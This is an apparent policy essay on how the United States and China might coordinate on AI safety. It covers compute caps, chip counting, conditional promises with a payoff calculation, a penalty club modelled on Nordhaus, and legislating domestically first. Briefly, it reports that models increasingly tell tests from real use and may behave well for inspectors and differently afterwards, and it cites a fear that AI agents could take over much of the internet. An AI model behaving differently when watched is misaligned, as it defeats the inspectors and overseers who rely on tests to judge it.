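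Counting chips makes it fairly easy to police a high cap on the operations used in training, but a low cap is very hard to police. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, then takes about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs some 32,000 chips drawing perhaps 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A run of 10^24 operations needs only 320 chips to finish in the same time, and they would fit in an ordinary server room. Policing a cap also gets harder over time, because better methods let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations.

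A country would also find it harder to count chips made in a rival country, such as Huawei's, than chips it had sold there. Even an accurate count wouldn't show what the chips are used for. Cloud companies can probably recognise a large training run on their own machines, but an inspector would need that level of access in both Hangzhou and San Francisco.

Agreements about tests have a separate problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel includes a Chinese nominee, models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model might therefore behave well for inspectors and differently afterwards, even if neither government cheated.

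Even the ban on narrow uses has an unhappy precedent. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 countries signed a treaty that banned such weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a huge programme for two decades. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would still be worth having, since both governments have their own reasons to stop private users from making pathogens, but it would give little assurance about what either government's own laboratories were doing.

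### Promises that depend on the other side

A country can also promise to hold back only if others do. This removes the outcome it fears most, holding back alone. The AI Futures Project suggests that Washington set a maximum level of risk for American companies, starting at the level the United States could achieve by itself. It could tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. A simpler version would be a law with a 30-day wait that rose to 90 days once China had one too.

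Each side would have to notice when the other stopped complying, though not immediately. Take two governments that each get 6 a month while both hold back and 3 a month while both race. A government that races alone gets 8. Over a year, honesty is worth 72. A government that cheats gets 8 a month until the other side finds out and starts racing as well, and 3 a month after that. If it cheats undetected for *m* months, its total is

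8*m* + 3(12 − *m*) = 36 + 5*m*.

This exceeds 72 only if *m* is more than 7.2, so inspectors are fast enough if they catch cheating within seven months. But suppose racing alone is worth 20 a month, because an early lead in self-improving AI might be permanent. The total becomes 36 + 17*m*, and cheating is worthwhile after little more than two months. A government that believes the winner takes everything needs much faster inspectors, and may conclude that no inspectors are fast enough.

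Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, and the United States and China are among the countries that have signed but not ratified it. A conditional AI law would avoid this if it started with modest duties that applied whatever other countries did, and only the heavier duties depended on China.

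### A club that penalises outsiders

The economist William Nordhaus proposed another way to deal with free riders in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries benefit from each other's emission cuts whether or not they make their own, so each is tempted to leave the effort to the rest. Members of his proposed club would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from nonmembers. In his simulations, coalitions that didn't penalize nonmembers held together only if they cut emissions very little, while small tariffs could sustain a large coalition. Higher carbon prices required larger tariffs.

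An AI club could require its members to impose the same tests and waiting periods on their developers, and penalise outsiders by restricting their access to customers, chips or data centres. Suppose China would lose 10 units by joining, because its developers would slow down and admit foreign inspectors, and gain 4 from fewer accidents that harm China. The rest of the world would gain 12. The world as a whole would be better off by 6, but China would be worse off by 6, so it would stay out unless the penalty were larger than 6.

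| Club members | Penalty for staying out | China's gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | −3 |
| United States and European Union | 5 | −1 |
| Both, with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | 8 | 2 |

Allies matter because no single market is large enough to sway China. Some of them also make most of the world's advanced chips. The penalty would hurt the countries imposing it too, particularly if China retaliated by cutting off rare earths. They would face that harm only if the threat failed, and would then have to choose between accepting it and backing down.

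A penalty gives a country a reason to join an agreement only if joining ends it. Amodei wants Washington to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Chip controls that stay in place whether or not China joins add nothing to its reasons for joining. The United States could make them a penalty for staying out by offering China chips if it accepted inspection, and Chinese scholars already describe the controls as an obstacle to talks. But China might then use the chips to speed up its AI development and break the rules. Renting China chips in third-country data centres would be safer than selling them, because the host could monitor their use and switch them off.

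Other countries would also have to want to join. AP quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, responding to Amodei's first essay. He objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance. Gomez was objecting to coordination among companies, but a club with rules set in Washington would invite the same complaint, and might push countries without frontier developers towards Chinese models.

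### Legislating first

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, countries coordinate before any serious domestic regulation. The group has since partly changed its mind. It now thinks it may be better to start with domestic regulation and expand from there, in part because if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and steal.

A domestic law would also be evidence against Ma Jihua's suspicion that Americans only want others to slow down. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. President Kennedy set a precedent for moving first in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons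 in the atmosphere so long as other countries did not. The partial test ban followed within two months, but his announcement was not the only cause, because negotiations were already years old and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened the American and Soviet governments.

Moving first may also weaken a country's bargaining position. If American companies are going to slow down anyway, China can wait and benefit. Kennedy guarded against this by making his promise conditional, and Congress could do the same by letting an agency shorten the waiting period if China did not adopt its own.

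Even a modest agreement needs domestic rules. Triolo told VOA that before the warning channel could work, both governments would need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, so its government could learn about an accident too late to warn anyone. Countries that agreed on a speed limit would need people who could check whether companies were keeping to it, and evaluators embedded in American companies would be learning how to do that. The American government's testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to WSOC-TV.

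A country that is several months ahead can also impose light duties and a few short waits on its own without losing its lead. A national law would probably also come sooner than an international agreement. Burnham hopes to have his compact signed at a summit in November 2027, but he acknowledged that the world needed to move sooner, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over much of the internet. Congress could act before the summit, and the United States would need a law in any case to make its own companies comply with whatever it signed.
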